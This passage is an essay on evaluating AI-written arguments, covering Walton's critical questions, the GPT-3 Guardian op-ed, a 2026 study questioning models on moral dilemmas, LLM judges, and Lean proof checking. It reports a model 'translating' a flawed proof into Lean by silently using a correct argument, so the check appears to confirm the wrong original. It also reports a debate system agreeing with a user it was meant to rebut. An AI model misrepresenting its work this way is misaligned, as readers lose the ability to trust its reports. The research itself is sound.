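The official may be fairly sure of each premise without being certain of any. For valid arguments, probability theory limits how much these doubts can add up to. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty, *u*. If premises *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ together entail a conclusion *C*, then

*u*(*C*) ≤ *u*(*A*₁) + … + *u*(*A*ₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the result to Patrick Suppes in 1966 and its later development to Ernest Adams.

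Suppose the official in the bridge argument is 90% sure that the girders have long cracks and 95% sure that the code requires closing any bridge with such cracks. These two claims entail that the code requires closing this bridge, so this part of the argument is valid. The claims have uncertainties of 0.10 and 0.05, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most their sum, 0.15, and its probability is at least 0.85.

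Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, proves the result with a matchbox. Suppose the box has length 1 and two broken matches have lengths equal to the premises' probabilities, here 0.90 and 0.95. Laid end to end, the matches would measure 1.85, so they must overlap by at least 0.85 to fit lengthwise in the box. The overlap represents the probability that both premises are true. Whenever both are true, the conclusion is also true, so its probability is at least 0.85.

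The figure of 0.85 is a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, and it holds whether or not the premises are independent. This is useful because the official will rarely know whether they are. If they are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. The conclusion could be more probable than that, because the code might require closure for some other reason.

With many premises, the bound becomes useless. Twenty premises that are each 95% probable have a total uncertainty of 1, so the conclusion could have a probability of zero. The standard example is a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket will very probably lose, but the million claims that each one will lose together entail that no ticket will win, which is false. Adams and Levine observed in 1975 that people who reason from only two, three or four premises are unlikely to reach highly improbable conclusions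 this way. But a model can produce a twenty-step argument as easily as a two-step one, and each step may look fine to a reader who checks them one at a time.

When adding up the premises' uncertainties, an assessor should leave out any premise the conclusion does not need, because including it can raise the conclusion's maximum uncertainty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dropping one unneeded premise lowers that maximum from 9/11 to 5/11.

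The probabilities here express how sure the official is after reading the report and the code, so she can use the bound without measuring the model's confidence. They are also idealised, as Edgington admits, since few people's degrees of belief are precise to two decimal places. The bound applies more naturally to "the code requires closing the bridge" than to "the town should close the bridge", because on Blair's view recommendations are wise or foolish rather than true or false.

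### Arguments without a guarantee

Edgington uses two examples to show how much depends on validity. If you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if they are playing tennis, and you are 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, you can consistently give Mary any chance of beating Sue, even zero. This is because it is possible for Mary to beat John, John to beat Sue, and Sue to beat Mary.

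Most everyday arguments, like the tennis case, are *defeasible*, which means the premises can give good reason for the conclusion, but new information can defeat the argument without showing that any premise is false. For example, someone might argue, "The bridge has carried traffic for sixty years without an accident, so it will be safe next month." If cracks appeared last winter, the conclusion can be improbable even when the premise is certain. We could make the argument valid by adding the premise that any bridge with such a record is safe for another month, and the bound would then apply. But all the doubt about the inference would become doubt about the new premise, and we cannot use the bound to find out how likely that premise is.

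The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of information that can defeat an argument. A *rebutter* gives a reason to think the conclusion is false, while an *undercutter* gives a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion. For example, if a wall looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall undercuts this reason, because the wall may still be red but would look red under the lamp even if it were white.

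Douglas Walton spent much of his career cataloguing defeasible arguments. An *argumentation scheme* is a common pattern of such reasoning, and each scheme comes with *critical questions* about the ways the pattern can fail. Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno listed 60 schemes in 2008. Blair points out that an assessor doesn't need the catalogue, because she can state the argument's pattern and work out what would have to be true for arguments of that pattern to be plausible.

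The best-known scheme is argument from expert opinion. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, gives it this form:

- Source *E* is an expert in a subject domain that contains proposition *A*.
- *E* asserts that *A* is true.
- Therefore, *A* is true.

Suppose the deputy asks for a stronger case and the model adds, "Dr Hale, a structural engineer, says the bridge is safe until the repairs, so it is safe until the repairs." Walton's six critical questions would apply as follows.

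- **Expertise.** How credible is Hale as an expert? She may have qualified last year or run a national laboratory. Under this heading Walton also asks whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious, so it would matter if she worked for a haulage firm that uses the bridge.
- **Field.** Is she an expert in the field to which the claim belongs? An engineer who designs tall buildings may know little about cracked girders.
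- **Opinion.** What did she say that implies the claim? "I saw no immediate danger" is a good deal weaker than "it is safe until the repairs".
- **Trustworthiness.** Is she personally reliable as a source? She may have misreported an inspection before.
- **Consistency.** Do other experts agree? The inspectors who reported the cracks may not.
- **Backup evidence.** Is her opinion based on evidence? She may have examined the girders, or only a photograph.

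Walton assigns the burden of proof separately for each question, so that a critic can't defeat every appeal to experts just by asking more questions. A program called Carneades implements this rule. If someone asks what evidence Hale had, the deputy has to produce some or the argument fails. If someone asks whether Hale is personally reliable or whether other experts disagree with her, the argument stands until the questioner brings evidence that she is unreliable or that they disagree. According to Walton, an argument gets stronger as it survives more questions, but it stays open to new ones.

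Moti Mizrahi objects to the scheme itself. He cites studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance, and concludes that an expert's word gives weak support or none. Walton replies that Mizrahi reads "if an expert says it, it is true" as a strict or statistical claim, when it is a defeasible presumption. That reply seems incomplete, because a presumption in favour of experts is reasonable only if experts in the field are right often enough, and calling it defeasible doesn't show that they are. The critical questions help more, because the official can use them to examine this particular engineer's track record and evidence.

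All six questions are about the expert the argument cites. The official would ask the same questions about a resident's letter that quoted Dr Hale, so she can use the scheme without knowing what the model believes. She does have to check that Hale exists and made the cited claim.

### A test on GPT-3

In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The text came from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year. The newspaper's staff and a computer scientist, Liam Porr, had asked it for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. It produced eight outputs, and human editors spliced sections of them into the article. Press Gazette reported that some readers complained the editing made it hard to judge how much of the writing came from GPT-3.

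Martin Hinton and Jean Wagemans assessed the article with a procedure designed for human arguments. In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?* they describe its four stages:

1. **Initial analysis.** Is there an argument here, and of what type? The assessor rewrites it in the form "conclusion, because premise" and looks for an obvious flaw.
2. **Process.** Does the argument bear on the matter under discussion, does it meet its burden of proof, and does its conclusion go beyond its premise?
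3. **Reasoning.** Is the premise acceptable? And is the "lever", the connection between premise and conclusion, solid? Each type of argument has its own question about the lever.
4. **Language.** Is the wording clear, consistent and coherent, and are hidden implications spelled out?

An argument has to pass every stage. If it fails at one, the assessor can reject it or send it back for rewording.

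Nine of the article's seventeen paragraphs seemed to contain an argument. Hinton and Wagemans set aside two that argued against the assigned conclusion and two that repeated earlier points, which left five.

One of the five arguments was that humans would not have to worry about fighting the writer, because they had nothing to fear. Hinton and Wagemans rewrote this as "They would not have to worry because they have nothing to fear". The argument passed on relevance, since the article was about whether to fear AI. But having nothing to fear is practically the same as not having to worry, so the conclusion added nothing to the premise. They rejected the argument as circular at the process stage.

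The conclusion of another argument was that the writer was a servant of humans, and its premise was "I only do what humans program me to do". They judged the premise true because everything software does is ultimately a product of its programming, though they noted that programmers neither foresee nor intend all of it. They also judged the inference sound, because anything that only does what another tells it to do can fairly be called its servant. They found no fault in the language, and this was the only one of the five arguments they accepted. They added that it was unlikely to persuade anyone, because a further argument would have to show that nobody need fear a servant of humans, and people have good reason to fear what other humans might order a servant to do.

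Even this verdict looks generous, because the argument arguably changes the meaning of its key phrase halfway through. The premise is true if "what humans program me to do" covers everything that results from the programming, intended or not, but the lever is solid only if the phrase means doing as one is told. A program that does things its makers never intended fits the first reading but not the second. The procedure includes a question about this under consistency, but that did not guarantee that the assessors would notice the problem.

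Two more arguments failed at the reasoning stage. One held that AI needs attention because any other living thing does. Hinton and Wagemans replied that an AI cannot have emotions and so is not like humans in the relevant way. Their reply depends on a claim about machine minds only because the argument was about AI, and they would have needed the same claim even if a human columnist had written the paragraph.

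The other was an appeal to authority. The article stated a hope of contributing to the philosophical debate about AI, then quoted an unnamed "American reader" who found the writing entertaining. Hinton and Wagemans reconstructed this as "This contributes to the debate, because one of my American readers said so", and rejected it because an anonymous reader is no authority. But the reader, as quoted, said nothing about contributing to a debate, so it would be at least as natural to say that the passage contained no argument. The way an assessor rewrites a text can therefore largely determine the verdict before she applies any test.

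The fifth argument, about rights for robots, was also rejected, leaving one acceptable argument out of five. Hinton and Wagemans thought the splicing harmless, since each argument stood in its own paragraph and did not rely on the others. That is reasonable for the individual verdicts, but one in five is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 argued well, because editors had chosen which passages to print. Hinton and Wagemans suspected that the unedited outputs contained an even lower share of relevant arguments. The result also concerns an old model. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, have since put critical questions to nine much newer ones. The earlier study's lasting finding is about the method. Hinton and Wagemans found little to suggest that machine-written arguments differ from human ones in ways that matter for evaluating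 them, with a pronoun as the main exception.

### Who is "we"?

The GPT-3 article argued that robots should have rights because "Robots are just like us." Hinton and Wagemans reconstructed the argument as "Robots need to be given rights, because we have rights". They thought it was off topic but tentatively accepted that the reasoning might pass, since the law already gives animals some rights. However, the argument failed on clarity because "we" normally includes both the writer and the readers, but the writer here was supposed to be a robot, and robots don't have rights. Hinton and Wagemans considered this the mistake that most clearly marked the author as non-human.

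Hinton and Wagemans supplied the premise "we have rights" themselves; it does not appear in the passage they quote. But the "us" in the original also depends on who is speaking. Blair recommends replacing any unclear pronoun with what it refers to, which here gives "People should give robots rights, because robots are just like people." This version no longer depends on the speaker, and Hinton and Wagemans say it is respectable enough to join the debate.

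Readers have to decide who the article's "I" refers to before they can judge whether a premise about "I" is acceptable. People wrote the opening of the prompt, "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence.", and GPT-3 continued in the same voice. The piece includes the sentence "I taught myself everything I know just by reading the internet", which RMIT, an Australian university, quoted in an article about it. If "I" is GPT-3, the sentence loosely describes how engineers trained a model on a very large amount of text, and a reader can compare it with the published account of that training. The same sentence would be a joke if a newspaper columnist had written it about themselves.

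Replacing the pronoun is not always enough. Suppose the model's case for closing the bridge had included "I have seen bridges in this condition collapse". If the official got the text straight from the model, "I" refers to a program that has never seen a bridge collapse, so the premise is false unless we reinterpret it as a remark about reports in the training text. If an engineer on the council copies the text into a letter and signs it, "I" refers to the engineer, and the premise may be true. The same words state a different premise in each document, and we need to know the source to tell which premise is meant.

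Who is speaking matters here because the premise offers someone's experience as evidence. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* argues more generally that when we have to rely on trust, we are assessing a claim as made by a particular person, rather than a proposition on its own, and that person's trustworthiness is relevant to whether we should accept it.

Often the official can avoid the problem by finding a premise that supports the same conclusion without relying on a witness. For example, she can check "Bridges in this condition have collapsed" against engineering records. This gives her a new argument, because the old one offered an observation as evidence that such collapses happen, while the new one states that they do. The new argument is usually better. If the records don't exist or she cannot get them, she has only the speaker's word for the premise, which raises the separate problem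 of testimony.

Identifying who wrote an argument is still much easier than deciding what the writer believes. To reject "I have seen bridges collapse", the official only has to know that a program wrote it and that the program had no way of seeing any bridge. A premise such as "I am convinced that the bridge will fail" is harder to judge because it is a claim about the writer's own belief. She can remove it and check whether the remaining premises are sufficient. In the bridge argument they would be, since the cracks and the code support closure whatever the writer believes. If the conviction were the only premise, she could not assess the argument without deciding whether the model has convictions and whether they count as evidence about bridges.

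## How well do current models' arguments stand up to questioning?

So far the official has judged the bridge argument only as written, but she can also question the model about it. If the model relies on the code, she can ask whether the code allows exceptions and judge the reply by the same tests as the original argument. In September 2026 Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas from a collection called MoralChoice and questioned each model about the argument it gave. They chose only dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better.

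### Four phases

Applied to the bridge, the procedure would run like this:

1. **Answer.** The model reads a description of the situation, with no list of options, and recommends closing the bridge. The researchers keep two texts: the reasoning trace that came before the recommendation, and the justification that a user would see.
2. **Identify the scheme.** For each text, a judge model picks the argumentation scheme that fits best, normally from 13 that the researchers had chosen as relevant to moral questions. It then rewrites the scheme's critical questions to fit the case. A general question about alternatives might become "Could the town close the bridge to lorries only?"
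3. **Defend.** The model answers every question.
4. **Score.** Two judge models independently mark each answer for Govier's acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, and then mark the whole defence on the same three criteria. A mark is 0 if the defence does not meet the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 1 if it fully does. A single 0 on any of these counts as a failure. When the judges disagree about whether a defence failed, a person decides.

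Each model is scored on how well it answers the questions that its own argument raises, not on what it recommends, so no answer key is needed. One model could recommend closing the bridge and another keeping it open, and both could score well. Most experiments on debate between models need questions with known answers because they check whether the right side won.

The procedure also makes no claim about belief, because the judges mark only what the model wrote.

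### Where the defences failed

Of the 6,778 sets of marks the judges gave, 18.2% contained a failure. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would have given 7,200 sets, but 400 were unavailable because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and refusals and formatting errors removed another 22.

| Model | Cells with a failure | Average mark | Commitment stability | Same scheme in both texts |
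|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (justifications only) | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.90 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 58.0% |
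| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.53 | 62.5% |

Two models account for about two-thirds of the failures. Llama's figure is partly due to a formatting fault. The model often didn't use the tags meant to separate its reasoning from its answer, so the software treated the whole reply as reasoning and the judges graded it as such.

Almost all of Claude's failures were on sufficiency. In 51.1% of its cells the defence as a whole did not deal adequately with the questions, and in 22.5% at least one individual answer gave too little support. It failed on every other criterion in 0.4% of cells or fewer. The judges gave its individual claims the second-highest marks for acceptability of the nine models. Its average mark was 0.79, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's, although DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in only 4.3% of cells.

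Sufficiency was the weak point for the other models too. Irrelevance almost never caused a failure, at under 0.5% for every model. The poorly marked defences were about as long as the good ones, with a median of 738 words against 767, but contained more hedging. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in defences with low marks for sufficiency, and about 9 times in the rest. Expressions such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27% of the low-marked defences and 19% of the others.

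A judge found that the model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument in only 144 cells (2.1%). In all 144, the defence as a whole was also judged insufficient.

Henselmans and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that a model's moral arguments are an imitation that fails once somebody challenges the individual steps. The results support that conclusion for one round of prepared questions, but the questioner never followed up on a weak answer, as a determined council member would. The facts are also given in the dilemmas, so acceptability is easier to achieve than it would be for the bridge, where somebody has to find out whether an inspection took place.

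Newer models have superseded at least six of the nine. In September 2026, ASCII.jp reported the release of Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as its flagship, 9to5Google reported on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and SiliconANGLE mentioned GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in its coverage of open models. Axios reported in April that Meta had followed its Llama models with Muse Spark. The researchers also ran the models that have a separate reasoning channel at a low reasoning setting. The failure rates may therefore be quite different for the newest models, or for the same models with more time to reason.

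### Was the reasoning easier to defend than the justification?

Henselmans and colleagues found that models' defences of their reasoning traces scored slightly higher than their defences of the text written for the user, even though the model has had a chance to tidy its case in that text. Across 3,182 pairs of scores from eight models, this held on average for every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where there was no reliable difference. The largest gap was 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. There were small exceptions. For instance, GLM 5.1 did fractionally better on the sufficiency of the whole defence when defending the text written for the user.

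The researchers suggest that a text written for users tends to leave out the trade-offs and possible failures that a good defence needs. The gap might also come from how the test was run. Models usually cannot see their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back in before asking about it. A model defending its reasoning could therefore see both the reasoning and the justification, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification. Length alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GLM 5.1 had the longest traces relative to its justifications and one of the smallest advantages. But the researchers did not run the obvious check of pasting the justification back in as well.

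For Claude and Gemini, the comparison is between the model's justification and the developer's summary of its reasoning. That summary may not match what the model originally wrote.

The two texts also often used different kinds of argument. The judge assigned them different schemes in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. The most common scheme in both was value-based practical reasoning, in which a value supports a goal and the goal supports an action. It accounted for about 72% of the reasoning traces and 67% of the justifications, while argument from consequences accounted for about 8% and 16%. For example, a model might reason that the town has a duty to protect its residents, and then tell the official that people could die if the bridge stays open.

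Some of these mismatches may come from the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did all the classifying. It had to choose one "most prominent" scheme for texts that may contain several arguments. Random errors would produce mismatches in individual dilemmas, but they wouldn't easily explain why appeals to consequences became more common overall. Only causal tests could show what produced the recommendation, and neither text necessarily describes it.

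### Is a concession a failure?

The judges also gave each defence a mark for *commitment stability*. A judge reads the original argument and all the answers and checks whether the model holds one position throughout or makes claims that shift and conflict. A defence gets the middle mark if it hedges or weakens the original position, and the lowest if it contradicts or abandons that position. "Position" means only what the model has put forward in the exchange, so the judge can give this mark from the text without deciding whether the model believes any of it.

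Henselmans and colleagues left commitment stability out of the failure rates because changing one's position can be a reasonable response to a new consideration. But a model that narrows its claim can still lose marks for sufficiency. Suppose the official asks whether closing the bridge to lorries would be enough, and the model replies that it might be, if an engineer confirmed it. This reply weakens the case for closing the bridge completely, but it may be the best advice in the exchange.

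Whether a model is right to qualify its answers matters most for Claude, which had the lowest commitment stability and the most failures. The dilemmas were chosen because neither option is clearly better, so a model that qualifies its answer under questioning could be more accurate than one that stands firm, or it could be evading every difficulty, which would make questioning it pointless. The researchers lean towards evasion because the qualifications appeared only after the questions, usually without an open retraction. But they say their marks record only that a claim became narrower, not whether the change was justified. They also searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", but 96.7% contained none, so the search did not settle the question.

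They think future tests should give the model a role in a situation where the people affected can accept or reject a concession. For now, Claude's 54.8% is best read as the share of cells in which a judge found some part of the defence insufficient, not the share of Claude's arguments that were bad.

### How far can we trust the judges?

Both judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also among the nine models tested, but they showed little sign of favouring themselves. GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude itself did, and the two judges disagreed about failure in only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's cells.

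Across all models, the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of 3,389 comparisons. Most defences passed, so even two judges who each failed 18.2% of them at random would agree about 70% of the time. On Claude's defences, where failures were common, the judges agreed only 71% of the time, though this was still above the rate of about half expected from random judges with the same failure rate.

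Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) examined six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released in 2024 and 2025, as judges of short debate replies. The models marked each reply on the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims, which concern whether a contribution is informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. On the first three, correlations between judges were generally high, from about 0.65 to 0.91, and models from the same company agreed especially closely. The six models scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on F1 against the competition organisers' own annotations of the same replies. F1 measures how well a judge passes the replies that deserve it and only those. A simple baseline scored 0.67 without missing any satisfactory replies, which a program can achieve by passing everything.

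In one of these debates, a simulated user argued that the Earth is not flat, and the system was supposed to argue back but agreed instead. The annotators failed the reply on all four maxims, while all six models passed it on all four. The reply plainly failed as a rebuttal, though one may doubt the annotators' marks for truthfulness, since what it said was true.

Models have done better in other comparisons with people. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, found them about as good as people at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches, each of which 15 people had already rated from 1 to 5. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. The stronger models tended to rank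 the speeches as people did but gave them lower scores. Qwen-72B gave speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, nearly two points below the human average. This suggests that we can trust a strong model's rankings more than its absolute scores. The failure rates that Henselmans and colleagues reported depend on absolute scores, because a defence fails when it gets the lowest score.

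The results also depend on which human judgments researchers use as the standard. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) gave 12 open models nearly 14,000 pairs of arguments and asked which argument in each pair was better, or whether they were tied. On logical quality, the best model matched the human judgment for 53% of pairs, while always choosing the first argument would have matched 48%. The model's advantage was clearer in its overall ranking of the arguments, which had a correlation of 0.47 with the human ranking, compared with 0.13 for always choosing the first. But only one crowdworker had judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

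Experts may not agree much either. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026), two expert annotators read 180 pairs of legal arguments and said which argument in each pair was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with the roughly 90 expected if both had chosen at random. A model that disagrees with one of these experts hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

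People agree much more when the questions are narrower. For *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators examine 51 debates and answer questions such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether they strengthened the speaker's thesis, which are close to Govier's criteria. The annotators' agreement averaged 0.86 on such questions but only 0.41 on who had won, using a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. None of the four models tested as judges averaged more than 0.3 in agreement with the annotators. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are old by now, but the study shows that people can apply these criteria consistently and that some models' judgments differ widely from theirs.

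More recent work tests whether models can tell when an argument has answered its critical question. An appeal to a named climatologist about the climate and an appeal to a talk-show host follow the same scheme, but only the first cites an expert. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) took fallacious arguments and, for each one, had a model write two new arguments on the same topic. One used the same scheme properly and the other used a different scheme. Three human annotators checked a sample of 72 same-scheme arguments and judged 67 valid.

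A detector that recognises only the scheme should label the same-scheme argument with the original fallacy, but not the other argument. Claude Sonnet 5, the successor to one of the judges in the Henselmans study, applied that label 31 percentage points more often to the same-scheme arguments. The gap was 46 points for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so the problem seems to shrink as models become more capable. How often the models wrongly called valid arguments fallacious also depended on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, without asking for the type, both Claude models flagged the same-scheme arguments less often than the benchmark's ordinary valid arguments.

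These detectors had to answer without reasoning first. The judges in the Henselmans study were given the critical questions and the model's answers, which may well have helped. Even so, the official has reason to check for herself whether an answer about Dr Hale's expertise settles the question, since a model judge may be responding to the familiar form of an appeal to an expert.

### Does arguing well go with judging well?

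De Wynter and Yuan think models can produce persuasive arguments without being able to recognise good ones. In their debates, people generally found the models coherent and persuasive, and 11% of those who debated a model equipped with formal rules of dialogue said they had changed their minds. But the models used as judges agreed poorly with the annotators, so de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can persuade without understanding the debate.

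This conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. They used different models as debaters and judges, to avoid models favouring their own text, so they never tested whether one model could do both. Poor agreement with annotators is also only indirect evidence about understanding. They do show that being able to write a persuasive case doesn't guarantee being able to assess one.

Persuasiveness is also a poor guide to how strong the argument is. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic. They ranked the debaters by crowdworkers' judgments of who was more persuasive, and separately by a formal theory of argument that determines which side won logically. Models ranked highest with the crowdworkers but did substantially worse under the formal rules,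 where people remained competitive. Giving the models access to retrieved documents, or having several models work together, widened the difference. So if the official finds the model's answers about the bridge impressive, she still has to check whether they answer her questions.

Models that judge arguments can also be swayed by them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and a small Qwen model judged claims about Covid and the climate after hearing from a single adviser. Their accuracy rose when the adviser argued for the right answer and fell sharply when it argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less when two debaters argued opposite sides. The Henselmans study was closer to the single-adviser setup, because its judges read critical questions and a model's answers to them, but no opposing case.

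## How much of the assessment can software do?

An argument can sway the language model that judges it. A much simpler program can judge a mathematical proof, and its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident the prose sounds. The best-known system of this kind is Lean, a programming language in which people and models write proofs that a computer can check.

### How Lean checks a proof

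In Lean, a theorem is a precisely stated claim, and its proof is code that derives the claim from assumptions and earlier theorems. The valid part of the bridge argument would look like this:

```
theorem must_close (Bridge : Type) (Cracked MustClose : Bridge → Prop)
    (b : Bridge)
    (p1 : Cracked b)
    (p2 : ∀ x, Cracked x → MustClose x) :
    MustClose b := p2 b p1
```

The first two lines introduce some bridges, two properties a bridge may have, and one particular bridge, `b`. The next two lines give the premises that `b` is cracked and that the code requires any cracked bridge to close. The claim is `MustClose b`, and the proof is `p2 b p1`.

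A part of Lean called the *kernel* checks this proof in two steps. Since `p2` covers every bridge, applying it to `b` gives "if `b` is cracked, `b` must close". Applying that to `p1` gives "`b` must close", which matches the claim, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof had been `p1` alone, it would have given only "`b` is cracked", which doesn't match the claim, and Lean would have reported an error.

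A research-level proof can take many thousands of such steps. A model may find them by insight or by trial and error, but the kernel checks only the finished code. A reader therefore doesn't need to trust the model, only the kernel, which is small compared with the rest of Lean. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so a second program can repeat the check. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to assess. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledges that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

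### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It accepts the bridge theorem whether or not an inspector found a crack, so the official still has to read the inspection report. Even in pure mathematics, people have to check three things.

Reviewers have to check the axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, but anyone can add more, and a bad one can make every claim provable. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. Both problems are easy to find because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and `sorry` shows up in the list.

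Bad definitions are harder to spot. The kernel doesn't check what `Cracked` means, so the proof would still pass if the official replaced it with `Painted` throughout. Mathematical definitions can mislead in subtler ways. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when it treats both as natural numbers. The equation *n* − 1 + 1 = *n*, which always holds in ordinary arithmetic, therefore fails for *n* = 0.

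Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the informal claim. A leaderboard on Lean's website, for example, uses software to verify solutions, but its organisers promise to review new problems carefully before admitting them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. OpenAI included Lean proofs of many results and warned that some of the others might contain errors. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier batch of ten results, each of which came with a formal proof.

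The warning proved justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a plus or minus sign was wrong, which broke the reasoning of one paper and also spoiled a construction that the other two needed. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problems, though other coverage credits outside experts. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long calculation, but the kernel would reject any step that depended on it.

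Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof soon after the release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

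A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or that it matters. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. No proof checker could have picked out those seven, though the selection is one expert's impression of a small part of the collection.

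Checking an argument also requires access to it. In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, to be mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is public, other mathematicians cannot check its steps and can only take OpenAI's word for the result.

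### When the checked proof is not the written one

When OpenAI publishes a Lean proof alongside a paper in ordinary mathematical English, readers may assume that the first confirms the second. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why it might not. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof they supplied was wrong, because it factorised *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof. It used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had passed might conclude that the original proof was right.

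The same thing can happen whenever the only goal is a proof that Lean accepts. The model revises its code until the kernel accepts it, and any valid proof of the theorem counts as success. If the written proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by using a different argument.

In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between this written proof and its Lean code. In one lemma, the written proof controls a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound from the written proof, by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve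 the problem, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

There are two arguments with the same conclusion, and the kernel has checked only one. That is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the formal statement matches the theorem. A mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's four-derivative bound still has to check the paper.

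Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't remove the problem, because someone would then have to compare the new English version with both the code and the original. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do that in every case. Their claim is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one paper with its code. They did this themselves, though they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

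### Adding up arguments for and against

The case for closing a bridge is defeasible, so a proof checker can't settle it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, automate part of the assessment of such cases:

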